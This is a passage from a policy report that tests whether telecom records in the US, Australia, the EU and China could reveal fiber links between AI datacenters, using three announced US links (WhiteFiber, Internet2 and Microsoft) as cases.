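The FCC had to let outside parties examine the evidence for new rules, but the evidence included competitors' prices, customers and routes. It therefore issued a protective order, which set binding conditions on who could see confidential material and how they could use it. Only outside lawyers and consultants who took no part in a company's competitive decisions could see the most sensitive data, and they had to promise to use it only in the FCC's proceeding.

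Reviewers worked inside a data enclave, a secure computer system run by NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. They could connect over an encrypted link or visit an office in Bethesda, Maryland. They could analyze the data with the software provided and save their work within the enclave, but could not download, print or email anything. NORC recorded what they opened and, before releasing their results, checked that these did not contain the underlying data.

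Fifty people had applied for access to the confidential data by July 2015. Eight parties objected, including one that represented 126 companies. Service Electric, a cable company, argued that a map of its fiber could help saboteurs. In its *Order and Modified Data Collection Protective Order* (2015), the FCC rejected the general objections as too late and, in any case, unfounded. It reasoned that qualified reviewers could see confidential information that was withheld from the public.

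But the same order reduced what reviewers could see, after other federal agencies raised concerns about critical infrastructure. The FCC replaced exact routes with lists of the providers that had fiber in each census block, or with the distance from a customer's building to the nearest fiber. It removed the street addresses of telephone exchanges and replaced customers' names with codes. Circuits faster than 1 Gbps would be listed only as above that speed.

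The FCC argued that these changes would hardly affect a study of competition, because once a provider has installed fiber, selling more than 1 Gbps over it costs little extra. But the changes would remove nearly everything useful to someone investigating AI links. A 2 Gbps business line and an 800 Gbps wavelength would look the same, and reviewers could not tell whether the customer was a bank or an AI developer. The FCC's own staff had the original data, and the agency offered to consider requests for other formats that did not increase the risk to infrastructure.

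The enclave shows that a regulator can let outsiders work with carriers' records without giving them copies. Its designers could have let approved inspectors see exact routes and capacities, although admitting foreign inspectors would raise separate legal questions.

### What the FCC collects now

The FCC designed the special access census as a one-time collection and has not made it annual. Its main regular collections cover other parts of the telecom business. In the Broadband Data Collection, internet providers report which homes and businesses they can serve and at what speeds. Form 477 covers broadband connections to customers, and the FCC used it in 2014 to identify companies that might have to answer the special access questions. Such data might list an AI campus as a business address without showing any private fiber to another campus.

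Carriers also report their revenue every year so that the FCC can calculate their contributions to telephone and internet subsidies. These reports divide revenue by type of service, including long-distance private lines, but not by route or customer. After serious network failures, carriers file confidential outage reports that may describe the loss of high-capacity circuits. An outage report can provide information about a long-distance link only if the link fails and its operator must report the failure.

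None of these collections regularly covers fiber routes, strand counts or lit capacity between US cities. The *Fiber Deployment Update* for 1998 appears to be the last FCC publication to report how much of their fiber long-distance carriers had lit.

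## Three known US links checked against the records

WhiteFiber, Internet2 and Microsoft have each announced fiber connections between distant AI datacenters in the United States. These connections provide a test of the formal records. If licensing files, securities disclosures, carriers' announcements and published maps would have led an analyst to these links, the same records might also reveal links that nobody has announced.

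### WhiteFiber's link in Georgia

WhiteFiber, a small listed company that rents out AI chips and datacenter space, announced Project Redwood in July 2026. The project joined two datacenters into one cluster at 111.2 Tbps over 83 km of dark fiber. WhiteFiber (2026) described this as "initial R&D testing" that used only part of the fiber's available spectrum. A full-spectrum test and a commercial launch were still to come. The company did not name the datacenters, the fiber's owner or the number of strands.

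On the same day, DriveNets (2026), which supplied the switches, described the link as a live commercial deployment and said both sites had clusters of Nvidia H200 chips. To validate the link, the companies compared the performance of racks within one site with that of two racks at different sites. They demonstrated a very fast connection, but neither company said how many chips used it, so the announcements do not show how large a training run the two sites could support together.

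By early October WhiteFiber was selling the system to businesses as Continuum. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the system connects two datacenters of QTS, a large datacenter company, over 12 strands of Zayo's dark fiber, and that its capacity is now 136 Tbps. DriveNets' *Scale-across AI*, a case study from late November, places both datacenters in Georgia. An outsider had to wait more than four months and combine several companies' publicity to learn the state, the building operator and the fiber owner. An inspector would still need the street addresses and the names of any customers.

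The 12 strands make six fiber pairs, so 136 Tbps is about 23 Tbps per pair, less than half the 51.2 Tbps that Epoch AI assumes for modern equipment. At Epoch AI's rate, the same strands could carry 307 Tbps. Some of them may be spares, since StorageReview's *WhiteFiber's Project Redwood Links Two H200 Clusters Into One 111.2 Tbps Supercluster* describes the fiber as redundant. If half are spares, each working pair carries about 45 Tbps, and WhiteFiber can add much less capacity without using its backup fiber.

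Haim, in *Inside WhiteFiber's long-distance scale-across deployment*, specifies that 136 Tbps is the total in one direction. A company that added both directions could describe the same link as 272 Tbps. Haim, who works for DriveNets, also reports that training jobs split between the sites ran nearly as fast as jobs at a single site, including jobs that need especially heavy communication.

Two sites training a model the size of Llama 4 Behemoth, with 2 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, would need to exchange 32 terabits per batch. At 136 Tbps this takes 0.24 seconds, just under the 0.25 seconds that Epoch AI allowed in its scenario. Twelve leased strands can therefore connect two sites for training at that scale, if the sites have enough chips.

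### What WhiteFiber's other records show

WhiteFiber's financial disclosures before July would not have led anyone to Georgia. In its first-quarter results, WhiteFiber (2026) discussed datacenters in North Carolina and Quebec and a loan to its Icelandic subsidiary, but did not mention a link between sites or a fiber lease. The closest hint was a deal to rent out H200 chips, in which the end customer would also support WhiteFiber's research and development.

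An analyst who read those results alongside the July announcement could easily have placed the link in Canada instead of the US. WhiteFiber has datacenters in Montréal and Saint-Jérôme, which are less than 83 km apart and could plausibly have been the link's two ends. One clue against this was that the Saint-Jérôme site serves Cerebras, which makes its own AI chips, whereas the linked clusters use Nvidia's.

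The announced delay is more useful for ruling out locations. WhiteFiber guarantees a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds. Light can travel at most 180 km through glass in that time, so the two buildings can be at most 90 km apart. This would rule out a link between Georgia and WhiteFiber's campus in North Carolina, but not one between two sites in Quebec.

WhiteFiber's chief executive, Sam Tabar, discussed the link on the company's second-quarter earnings call in August. According to The Motley Fool's *WhiteFiber (WYFI) Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), he repeated the capacity and distance and said that the company was still checking how specific customers might use the technology and was not yet disclosing every aspect of it. The call, a month after the press release, is the only securities disclosure in the comparison that describes one of the three links.

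A lease of 12 strands may matter too little to investors to require disclosure, even for a company as small as WhiteFiber and even if a training cluster depends on the fiber. At Epoch AI's prices, burying a new 83 km cable would cost about $4.4 million, and leasing a few strands in an existing one should cost much less. By comparison, WhiteFiber had revenue of $28.8 million in the second quarter, and its contract to supply 576 chips in Iceland is worth $87.5 million.

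Zayo's own announcements concern much larger projects. *Zayo & Nvidia boost US fibre for AI infrastructure* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a plan for more than 8,000 miles of new fiber, with six new long-haul routes and additional fiber in ten busy markets. WhiteFiber's link is 52 miles long and was already working when Zayo announced that plan in August. Zayo's statewide certificate for Georgia would not help document this link either.

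A map of Zayo's network might show a cable near both QTS buildings, but it would look the same whether WhiteFiber leased 12 strands or none.

WhiteFiber has also applied for patents on the system. The US patent office normally publishes applications 18 months after the first filing, so these may eventually provide an official description of how the link works. But a patent only has to explain the invention, not where the company has installed it.

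### Internet2's network for an unnamed company

Internet2, the US network for universities and laboratories, has built the first phase of a network for one of its industry members. According to Deaton, an Internet2 vice president, this phase connects two datacenters 300 km apart at 57.6 Tbps. Internet2 planned to connect three more datacenters by the end of the year, adding 80.8 Tbps. The whole network would then have a capacity of more than 138 Tbps and extend over 3,400 km. Deaton does not name the company, the five sites or the owner of the fiber.

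Deaton is unusually clear that the network is for distributed AI training and research, and writes that the collaboration will help create "leading production models". This suggests that the unnamed member develops large AI models, although Deaton does not say so directly.

The completed link uses a single fiber pair, so it carries 12.5 percent more per pair than Epoch AI assumes. WhiteFiber's capacity is hard to interpret without the number of strands. The company described its July result as roughly double the capacity of comparable published trials. If that test used the same 12 strands as the commercial system, each pair carried 18.5 Tbps on average, about a third of what Internet2's single pair carried over more than three times the distance.

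The planned total of 138 Tbps is the sum of 57.6 and 80.8 Tbps, not the capacity between any two sites. Connecting three more datacenters requires at least three more links, so if the 80.8 Tbps is the combined capacity of those links, they will average 27 Tbps or less. The slowest would then have at most a fifth of the planned total.

An inspector who started from the formal records would have almost nothing to search for. Internet2 is a nonprofit, so it does not report to shareholders. Its customer may be a listed company, but the announcement does not identify it. State commissions file their dockets by company, and Deaton names neither a carrier nor a state. A US nonprofit's public tax return lists its highest-paid contractors, which might reveal a fiber supplier but would not show what the supplier had connected.

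Maps may also miss these links. The 20 providers in InterTubes do not include Internet2, and a map of Internet2's national backbone would not necessarily show the AI network, which is separate from it. The remaining links must cover about 3,100 km, or around 1,000 km each if there are three, and the InterTubes data had its largest gaps on such long routes. Even a map that shows the right cable may not reveal the first link, which occupies only two strands, less than 1 percent of a 288-strand cable.

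### Microsoft's network between Wisconsin and Atlanta

Microsoft has named the Fairwater datacenters in Wisconsin and Atlanta as the ends of its link, and it both owns and uses the network. The two sites are about 1,000 km apart in a straight line. Microsoft combined newly built fiber with fiber it had acquired years before.

In a 2025 keynote, Microsoft's Scott Guthrie said that the company's wide-area network for AI supported up to 400 terabits of bandwidth, presumably per second. That network joins datacenters around the world, so an inspector cannot treat 400 Tbps as the capacity between Wisconsin and Atlanta. Guthrie also said the network made it possible to train across several regions, which is weaker evidence than a test on a particular route.

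A search of formal records could at least start with a known company and two known places. Securities filings are an unlikely source, given Microsoft's size. Microsoft is a Lumen customer, and Lumen may supply some of the fiber, but it has not announced that any of Microsoft's strands run from Wisconsin to Georgia.

State certificates are also unlikely to help. The cable probably crosses Tennessee or a nearby state, but Tennessee's statute probably doesn't require a certificate for a line that serves only Microsoft's own datacenters.

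InterTubes omits Microsoft but may well include some of the conduits that Microsoft uses. Microsoft's older fiber could appear on the map under the name of the company that installed it or of another provider in the same conduit. An analyst in 2015 would have had no reason to connect such a route with AI, since neither datacenter existed yet.

### Announcements compared with formal records

In the table, "missing" means a record does not include the link or the filing rules give no reason to expect it there. "Sealed" means the parties probably have the information in a private contract. The entries for certificates are based on the filing rules, not on a search of every docket. The entry for WhiteFiber's securities disclosures covers its first-quarter results and its August call, not its full quarterly reports.

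| Record | WhiteFiber in Georgia | Internet2's AI network | Microsoft's Fairwater network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcements by the operator and its partners | Found: state, building operator, distance, strands, fiber owner and capacity. Missing: addresses and customers | Found: number of sites, distance, capacity and, for the first link, fiber pairs. Missing: sites, user and fiber owner | Found: both sites, user and partial history of the fiber. Missing: capacity of this link |
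| Securities disclosures | Found: capacity and distance, a month after the press release. Missing: sites and fiber lease | Missing: Internet2 has no shareholders, and its customer is unnamed | Missing: the cost is probably immaterial to Microsoft |
| State certificates | Missing: Zayo's authority covers all of Georgia | Missing: no known state or carrier to look up | Missing: private fiber probably needs none |
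| Carrier announcements | Missing: Zayo's August plan is for later construction | Missing: no known carrier to look up | Found: Microsoft is a Lumen customer. Missing: any tie to this route |
| Published maps | Possible route only. Missing: user and strands | Missing: InterTubes excludes Internet2 | Possible route only. Missing: Microsoft as a user |
| Fiber contracts | Sealed: endpoints, route and terms | Sealed: fiber owner and route | Sealed: terms for leased or purchased fiber |

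An analyst who had only the formal records, without the announcements, would probably have missed all three links. WhiteFiber's earnings call is the only record that describes a link directly, but Tabar was promoting a product the company had already made public. If WhiteFiber had wanted to keep the link quiet, it could have left it out of the call, and it would probably have had no duty to disclose it.

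These three links are unusually easy to find. WhiteFiber and DriveNets publicized their links to attract customers, and Internet2 did so to show its members what its engineers could do. An operator evading a limit on the size of AI clusters would have reason to hide its links. Three announced cases also cannot show what fraction of links the records would reveal, since nobody knows how many unannounced links exist or whether they resemble these.

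A link that wasn't found in these records may still be documented. WhiteFiber's full quarterly reports could mention the lease. County offices may have permits for the cables into the QTS buildings or for Microsoft's new construction, possibly under a contractor's name. The search is also much easier in hindsight. Someone who knows that Zayo supplies fiber to WhiteFiber in Georgia can look for a particular lease. Without that knowledge, they would have to start with every Zayo cable in the country, which would leave far too many possibilities.

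For all three operators, the capacity figures came only from the operator or a supplier working with it. On dark fiber, the customer sets the capacity, and the fiber's owner doesn't have to know it. WhiteFiber's figure rose 22 percent between July and October with no new fiber announced. The company's July plan to light more of the spectrum would be enough to explain the increase.

Internet2's engineers designed the connection and installed the equipment, though Internet2 is not the network's end user. It therefore knows the capacity and could give it to a regulator with the power to ask for it. DriveNets, which supplied WhiteFiber's switches, has similar knowledge of that link, but telecom filing rules apply to carriers, not equipment makers.

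Repeating the FCC's census of dedicated lines under the same rules would not supply the capacity figure, because Zayo could report zero for WhiteFiber's dark fiber. The lease should be more useful, since its 12 strands imply a ceiling of 307 Tbps, a little over twice the capacity WhiteFiber reports.

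## Network maps filed with regulators in Australia and the European Union

Australia requires its main carriers to file digital maps of their fiber every year with the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces competition law, including in telecoms. The ACCC made the rule in December 2007 to help it analyze competition between networks. The Australian files are a better test than the FCC's census of dedicated lines or the ITU's map of what routine, compulsory collection can show about links between datacenters. The FCC ran its census only once, and operators can stay off the ITU's map by declining to answer.

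### The Australian rule

Section 151BU of Australia's *Competition and Consumer Act 2010* (Office of Parliamentary Counsel, 2025) lets the ACCC order carriers, and companies that sell services over carriers' networks, to keep records and submit reports based on them. The ACCC can choose the companies by name and set the format and timetable.

The Act also limits this power to records containing information relevant to the competition rules, network access or a few other telecom laws, such as those on broadband funding. The list does not include national security or AI. A minister can direct the ACCC to make a particular rule, but only if the agency already has the power to make it.

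The December 2022 version of the ACCC's rule, *Audit of Telecommunications Infrastructure Assets*, names 26 companies or corporate groups. They include the large telecom firms Telstra, Optus, TPG and Vocus, and NBN Co, the government company that runs the national broadband network. The list also includes electricity companies such as TransGrid, three state railway bodies, a datacenter firm called Edge Data Centres, and AARNet, the Australian research network. It covers electric utilities, which Kraushaar's US survey left out, and research networks, which the US study InterTubes left out.

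Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta are not on the list. A cloud company that lays fiber only for its own use is probably neither a carrier nor a seller of services under Australian law, in which case the ACCC could not add it.

Small carriers may not have to report either. In *Audit of Telecommunications Infrastructure Assets* (2020), which explains a round of amendments, the ACCC said it was adding three companies because their assets were large enough to affect its analysis of rival infrastructure. A firm whose only asset is one cable between two campuses might never meet that test. The FCC, by contrast, refused to exempt small providers from its census.

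### What the maps contain

Each company must record its network as it stands on January 31 and file the map by March 1. The standard format is a vector file, which stores lines and points with coordinates, so an analyst could plot the fiber routes and datacenter locations on the same map. The company must explain every symbol and tell the ACCC if it has changed its methods or assumptions since the previous year.

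The rule divides a network into the customer access network, which connects users to a local exchange or node, and the core network, which is everything else. Long-distance fiber between datacenters would normally count as core. Companies must also map their access networks, including fiber dedicated to a single customer. The Australian files should therefore include the last few miles to a datacenter, which were missing from much of the American data.

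For core fiber, a company reports the "geographic extent" of what it owns and operates, which the rule defines as its physical location. Since 2013 it has also had to mark the parts of the network that it leases to third parties or runs on their behalf, and this is the rule's most useful feature for finding links between AI datacenters. If a cloud company leased dark fiber from Vocus between Sydney and Melbourne, Vocus's map should distinguish that route from those that only Vocus uses.

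The mark may reveal little. The rule does not specify how much of a cable a company must lease out before marking it, so a cable with 12 of its 288 strands leased could look the same as one leased in full. Carriers commonly lease fiber to each other, so almost every line on a busy route might have the mark. The company does not have to name the customer, count the strands in the cable or give a data rate. The file also has no field for the two sites that a leased link connects.

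The text also contains a drafting error. The paragraphs on core networks skip from (2) to (4), but the annual reporting duty refers to paragraphs (2), (3) and (4). Read literally, the duty omits paragraph (5), which covers networks that a company runs for others. The ACCC surely meant to include it, but an operator could cite the wording to justify leaving those networks out.

A yearly map can also be more than a year out of date. A lease that began on February 1, 2026, would first appear in the file due on March 1, 2027. A lease that began in February and ended in December would not appear at all, and neither would new equipment on existing strands.

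The ACCC collects much more detail about mobile networks. For each mobile site, an operator must report an identification number, the coordinates, the technology and the radio frequency bands in use. In 2020, when the ACCC extended the coverage maps to show each frequency band, Telstra objected that this was an unnecessary burden. The ACCC replied that two networks that appear to have equal coverage could serve customers differently if one had an extra band that added capacity. The same reasoning applies to cables with different numbers of strands, but the ACCC has not applied it to them, presumably because mobile customers notice congestion and nobody had complained of a shortage of strands.

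A company that breaks the rule faces civil penalties, and the Act also provides for injunctions. The Act rules out criminal proceedings for the breach itself, but has a separate section on incorrect records.

### Who can read the maps

The maps go to the ACCC, not to the public, but the agency can publish a report or extracts from it, or show them only to people it names, on conditions it sets. Anyone who breaks the conditions commits an offense and can be fined up to 100 penalty units, the standard amounts Australian law uses to set fines.

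This resembles the FCC's protective order, and in principle the ACCC could put an inspector on the list of permitted readers. But the ACCC must first be satisfied that disclosure would be likely to promote competition in telecom markets or help one of the listed telecom laws work, and checking compliance with an AI agreement serves neither purpose. It must also consider the carrier's legitimate commercial interests. It has to give the carrier at least 28 days to comment on a draft notice and wait at least another 28 days after the final one, so a release takes at least eight weeks.

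In February 2011 the ACCC published the data in a much less revealing form, as a list of telephone exchange areas in which more than two companies owned fiber. The list showed where customers had a choice of networks, but a reader could not have traced a route from it.

### The 2025 review and the proposed wholesale rule

The ACCC's *Record keeping rules review 2025 consultation* (2025) dates the last thorough review of the map rule to 2017. In 2025 the agency reviewed the rule again, along with several other collections of telecom data. It consulted in July and again in September and October, then amended the rule on November 28, according to the ACCC's *2025 amendments to record keeping rules* (2025). It published the final report a week later.

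The consultation was mainly about mobile service. ACCAN (2025), a consumer organization, welcomed proposals to cover mobile resellers, infrastructure sharing between operators, and projects partly funded by governments. None of these proposals would add strand counts or capacity to the fiber maps.

In July, the ACCC proposed removing some regional network owners from the list, including Queensland Capacity Network, which would have made the maps less complete. A volunteer group for rural internet users objected (Sparrow, Kitchener and colleagues (2025), in *ACCC Record Keeping Rules Consultation 2025*). The ACCC had added the company only five years earlier because its network was large enough to matter, and the group valued its long-distance links to places with few other networks. Such places may also have the cheap land and power that attract AI datacenters, so removing a regional carrier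 for simplicity could remove the fiber that an inspector most needs to see.

The review also produced a plan for two new rules, one on retail services and one on wholesale services and networks. According to Sparrow and colleagues, the July version of the wholesale rule would require wholesalers to report twice a year which services they had sold and to whom. The reports would be due six weeks after March 31 and September 30, so most new contracts would be reported much sooner than under the map rule.

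The words "to whom" would fill one of the largest gaps in the maps, but they also worried the industry. The Internet Association of Australia's *Record Keeping Rules Review 2025* (2025) warned that the ACCC would gain too much access to sensitive dealings between businesses. It added that if the agency published figures from the reports, competitors might deduce the underlying commercial data.

But the proposed rule covers broadband, mobile and telephone services. Wholesalers would report broadband connections by the point where they join the national network, and mobile operators would name their five largest resellers. A dark fiber lease between two datacenters fits none of these categories. The ACCC's *Wholesale and networks record keeping rule consultation* (2026) opened on March 27 and took comments until April 24. In its *Submission to Australian Competition and Consumer Commission*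 (2026), the consumer organization ACCAN asked for data on congestion, speeds, data caps and what happens to customers when a wholesaler stops service. These are reasonable requests to make of a broadband regulator, and they suggest that pressure for more reporting will come from customers who have slow home internet.

### The dark fiber rule that the ACCC dropped

In 2019 the ACCC came close to collecting data on dark fiber itself. A 2018 market study had found limited competition in supplying it, including to the points of interconnect, where other companies' networks meet the national broadband network. An internet provider needs transmission to these sites to reach its customers. If few companies sell fiber there, small providers may have to pay high prices or stay out of the market.

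The ACCC published a draft rule on February 18 that would have applied at first to Telstra, TPG, Nextgen, Vocus, Optus and Superloop. According to Computerworld's *Telcos wary of ACCC push for scrutiny of dark fibre, NBN wholesale*, each company would have reported the number, length and price of its dark fiber links, and the point of interconnect where each one ended. Companies that had suitable fiber but did not sell it would also have had to report. The ACCC wanted this because Telstra sold dark fiber only in particular cases and Optus apparently not at all, so sales records alone would have understated how much fiber was available.

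A companion rule would have covered wholesalers that combine broadband access with transmission and resell the package to smaller providers. They would have reported each customer's name and contracted capacity. Together, the two drafts included most of what an inspector would want to know about a link, but for different products. The dark fiber draft included length and price but left out the customer, while the broadband draft did not cover the fiber.

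All four carriers that responded opposed the rules as costly and unnecessary. TPG argued that dark fiber "is not bottleneck infrastructure" because any carrier could build its own. TPG and Vocus pointed out that customers could instead buy transmission capacity, which the ACCC already regulated in parts of the country. ACCAN, the consumer organization, replied that without the data the ACCC could not tell whether the market was working.

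The ACCC dropped both rules on May 16, three months after proposing them. The ACCC's *Consultation paper* (2019) attributes the decision to developing competition among the broadband wholesalers, which had largely dealt with customers' concerns, and to the increasing availability of alternatives to dark fiber, including competitively priced transmission and a new NBN Co product that let providers connect directly to its network. In *ACCC nixes reporting rules for dark fibre providers*, Bushell-Embling (2019) reports that the companies would have had to file every quarter and that the agency promised to reconsider if competition diminished.

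The dark fiber rule would have missed most AI links anyway. A carrier had to report a link only if it ended, or could end, at a point of interconnect, and two AI datacenters don't need to route their private fiber through one. If WhiteFiber's 12 strands had run between two buildings in Sydney, the lease would probably not have appeared in the reports. The draft fields also counted links rather than strands, so a link with six fiber pairs might have been recorded as a single entry, just like a link with one pair.

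The ACCC's reasons for dropping the plan matter more for an AI agreement than the data fields it would have collected. The agency considered the data worth the cost only while it suspected the market was failing. A competition regulator has little reason to ask who is buying fiber where many carriers compete to sell it. An AI developer can also most easily obtain a link in those places, and can choose among suppliers that will keep it confidential.

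### Authorization and information powers in the European Union

European Union telecom law places only a light registration duty on companies but gives regulators broad power to request information. The main law is the European Electronic Communications Code, a 2018 directive that each member state must put into national law. Under the Code's general authorization, a company may build and run a network without an individual license. A member state may require the company to notify the regulator, but the company can then start work without waiting for a decision.

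The Code also limits what a regulator can ask for in the notification to the company's name, legal form, registration number, address, website and contact person, the countries concerned, a short description of the network or service, and an estimated starting date. It cannot ask for a route map or a strand count. The notification provides slightly more than the FCC gets under its blanket certificate, because the regulator learns that the company exists, but less than Middle Mile Infrastructure told South Dakota.

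In Germany, the duty to notify applies to commercial operators of public networks and to providers of services offered to the public. It does not apply to a cloud company that connects its own datacenters and sells nothing to outsiders. As in Meta's case, it could apply if the company sold spare fiber.

Regulators have much stronger powers after a network is running. Article 20 of the Code lets them require network and service providers to supply all the information regulators need for their tasks under the Code. This includes plans for future networks that could affect wholesale services, and network data detailed enough for local surveys. If the answers are insufficient, the regulator can turn to other companies in telecoms or "closely related sectors," which might include a cloud company. A regulator studying competition in high-capacity lines could therefore demand routes, strand counts,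 customers and lit capacity.

Each request must give reasons and be proportionate to the task. As in Australia, the tasks concern competition, access and coverage. For example, the Code requires regular geographic surveys of how far broadband networks reach, so that governments can find places with poor service. Such a survey may show exactly which homes in a village can get fiber but omit the cable between two datacenters outside the village.

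### Ducts without cables

The EU's closest equivalent to the Australian maps is a system of registers for infrastructure that could hold new cables. The Gigabit Infrastructure Act, a 2024 regulation that has largely applied since November 2025, is meant to make building networks cheaper by helping companies reuse existing ducts and poles. Telecom operators, public bodies, and owners of electricity, gas, water and transport networks must provide the location or route of their infrastructure, its type and current use, and a contact through a national information point.

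The Act defines physical infrastructure as the parts of a network that host other parts without becoming active themselves, such as pipes, ducts, manholes, masts and poles. It excludes cables, "including dark fibre." A complete register would therefore show a pipe between two cities but not any cables inside it. An inspector could learn where someone might have laid a cable, which is roughly what InterTubes shows for the United States, but with better coordinates.

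The Act also requires operators to share details of planned construction, including its location, type and expected dates. This could give early warning of a new trench, but not of a link over existing fiber. A company that builds only for itself may fall outside the definition of a network operator. Operators entitled to the information can still be refused it on grounds such as network security, national security or business secrets.

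### Germany's infrastructure atlas

Germany goes further than the minimum set by EU law. Its telecom regulator, the Federal Network Agency, runs an infrastructure atlas that includes fiber lines as well as ducts, masts and other sites. Companies that own or run public supply networks must provide data, so the atlas covers utilities and transport networks along with telecom carriers.

The public cannot browse the map. The agency grants access to public authorities, companies planning to build telecom networks, and their consultants. Applicants need a relevant purpose, generally a broadband project in a particular area, and must keep what they see confidential. A separate public broadband atlas shows the speeds available at different places but not the cables that provide them.

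Suppose a company leases fiber between datacenters near Frankfurt and Berlin. A town on the route that is planning a broadband project could apply to see the infrastructure in its own area, and might find the cable and a contact for its owner. It would have to ask the owner whether any strands were free. The town would not learn that an AI developer was using some of them, and it would have no grounds to see the rest of the route to Berlin. A carrier planning a national route might see a larger area under the same conditions. Only the agency's staff could readily view the whole path, and even they would not see the customer's name or the lit capacity, because the atlas exists to help people find infrastructure they can share.

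Foreign inspectors have no broadband project, so they fit none of these groups. The technical system would suit them well because it already restricts users by area and purpose, but the permitted purposes would have to change.

### Cloud companies' own networks

The European Commission proposed a Digital Networks Act in January 2026 to replace the Code. Telecom carriers had long complained that cloud and content companies run networks as large as theirs under lighter rules, and a 2024 Commission paper had raised the idea of equal rules for both. The proposed act's main change to market entry would reduce paperwork by letting a company notify one national regulator and then operate across the EU. The act relies on voluntary conciliation for disputes between carriers and large cloud or content companies.

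Neither measure would make a cloud company report the fiber that connects its own datacenters. The European Parliament and the member states can still change the text, and a broader definition of who must answer regulators' questions could require such reports. Conciliation, even if it were binding, would not cover the gradients that one developer sends between its own sites, because it concerns traffic that companies exchange with one another.

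### What a liberalized state can compel

A state with private, competing carriers can make them map their fiber every year and mark what they lease to others, as Australia does. It could use the same power to collect customers' names and contracted capacity. The ACCC's 2019 drafts, since abandoned, included both, and the FCC collected both for lit circuits in a one-time census. European regulators could probably demand the same information for a market study.

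Strand counts would be the easiest data to add, because the Australian files already contain a line for each fiber route and a count could be attached to it. Carriers need to know roughly how many strands they have in order to sell them, although Kraushaar's survey suggests that some would send estimates. Australia and the EU leave strand counts out of their routine collections because regulators don't need them to determine whether customers have a choice of networks.

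A carrier may not know the lit capacity of its dark fiber, so the state would have to ask the customer. Australia's record-keeping power does not cover customers that are neither carriers nor sellers of telecom services, and Europe's covers them only if the regulator can tie the question to its work on telecom markets. These limits also make it harder to learn the capacity of a cable that an AI developer has built for itself, since there may be no carrier to ask.

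## China and other countries with state-owned carriers

Australian and European regulators can question carriers in detail but have less power over a company that lays fiber for itself. China restricts who may build and sell the fiber. The State Council's *Telecommunications Regulations* (中华人民共和国电信条例, 2000) divide the industry into basic services, which provide the public network, and value-added services, which run over it. Leasing or selling bandwidth, wavelengths, fiber, cables or ducts counts as a basic service. A company needs a central government license to offer one, and the state must own at least 51 percent of the company. In China, a lease like the one for WhiteFiber's 12 strands in Georgia would therefore need a state-controlled seller.

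The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issues these licenses, and four companies matter for long-distance fiber. China Telecom and China Unicom inherited the old fixed telephone networks. China Mobile started with mobile phones and has since built a national fiber backbone. China Broadnet grew out of cable television and is the smallest. MIIT's monitoring bureau counted only the first three for fixed broadband in its statistics for the first half of 2025, but all four for mobile phones (上半年移动互联网累计流量同比增长16.4%, 2025).

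The central government controls all four carriers, but they run separate networks and compete for customers. Anyone who wanted a complete set of Chinese records would therefore have to combine several companies' files. If a link started on China Mobile's fiber and ended on China Telecom's, each company might have a record of only its own part.

An applicant for a basic telecom license in China must describe its network in far more detail than Meta's fiber subsidiary did in South Dakota. Under the *Measures for the Administration of Telecommunications Business Licensing* (电信业务经营许可管理办法), in force since September 2017, the application includes a technical plan with the network's structure, size, construction schedule, equipment and connections to other networks. Experts review the plan, and the ministry has 180 days to decide. A national carrier needs at least 1 billion yuan of registered capital.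 The license lasts five or ten years, so the plan on file may be long out of date.

Every licensed company must also report to the ministry in the first quarter of each year on what it built in the previous year. The measures make this part of the report public, except for trade secrets. Companies could easily use that exception to withhold routes, strand counts and customers' names.

### The 2017 notice on datacenter companies

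Companies in China that sell datacenter services, internet access or content delivery (the storage of copies of websites close to their users) largely cannot lay their own cable instead of leasing from a carrier. MIIT's *Improving and Regulating the Internet Services Market* (2017) bars them from building telecom facilities without authorization and from using network infrastructure from anyone who lacks the appropriate license. The licensing measures also require companies that provide access services to rent what they need from licensed basic carriers.

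The notice's phrase "without authorization" implies that a company could get permission, but the obvious way to do so is to obtain a basic license, which requires majority state ownership. The legal database China Justice Observer lists the notice as valid nationwide, under the title *Notice on Cleaning Up and Regulating the Internet Access Service Market* (2017).

Two other rules in the notice should improve the carriers' records. The first bars datacenter and internet access companies from subleasing network capacity to others in the same businesses, so a Chinese carrier should have a contract with the company that runs the datacenter more often than a US carrier does. In the United States, the same fiber strands can pass from an electric utility to a carrier and then to a reseller before they reach the user. The second rule requires carriers to check whether each customer is eligible to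 lease capacity and how it uses what it leases.

If companies obey these rules, a few carriers hold nearly complete records of the links between commercial datacenters. For each link, they should have the endpoints, route, strand count and customer, and the data rate where they also run the equipment. An inspector would need to visit only a few head offices, rather than dozens of carriers and every cloud company that has laid its own fiber.

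How well companies obey the rules is less clear. The ministry issued the notice as part of a cleanup campaign, and the problems it lists include unauthorized construction, repeated subleasing and carriers' careless control of network resources, so these were probably not rare. The notice threatens offenders with a failed annual review and the loss of their license at renewal. The fines under the licensing measures are much weaker, at 5,000 to 30,000 yuan (roughly $700 to $4,200) for renting from an unlicensed supplier or subleasing capacity. For running an unlicensed telecom business, the State Council's regulations allow fines of up to five times the illegal income.

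The carrier's customer may also be a datacenter company that leases the fiber between two of its buildings and rents both buildings to an AI developer. The developer would then appear in the datacenter company's files but not necessarily in the carrier's. As in other countries, a carrier that leases out dark fiber may not know the data rate, because the customer supplies the optical equipment. Alibaba and Tencent have designed their own equipment for links between datacenters.

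The notice regulates businesses that provide datacenter, access or delivery services to others. An AI developer with two buildings full of its own chips may not be such a business, in which case the ban on building would not explicitly apply to it. The State Council's regulations partly close this gap by placing dedicated networks, which serve their owners rather than the public, under the ministry's planning. Projects above a certain size need the ministry's consent before they go to other agencies for approval, though a short cable could fall below that threshold. A US company that lays a private cable has no comparable duty to the FCC.

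### Fiber that belongs to railways, the power grid and the military

Dedicated networks are the largest likely gap in the four carriers' records. China's railways run fiber along their tracks to control trains, and the grid companies hang it on their transmission lines to control the flow of power. The operators of these networks have to apply for a telecom license only if they start selling service to others.

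Every large AI campus needs a high-voltage power line, and a strand or two of fiber inside the cable on top of the pylons may reach the site before any carrier does. A grid company that leased those strands to a datacenter would be selling a basic service and would need a license, but it might not need one if it built and ran the datacenters itself. Ownership further blurs the boundary between carriers and other companies, since investment arms of State Grid, the largest grid company, and of Alibaba both became shareholders in China Broadnet's network company in 2020.

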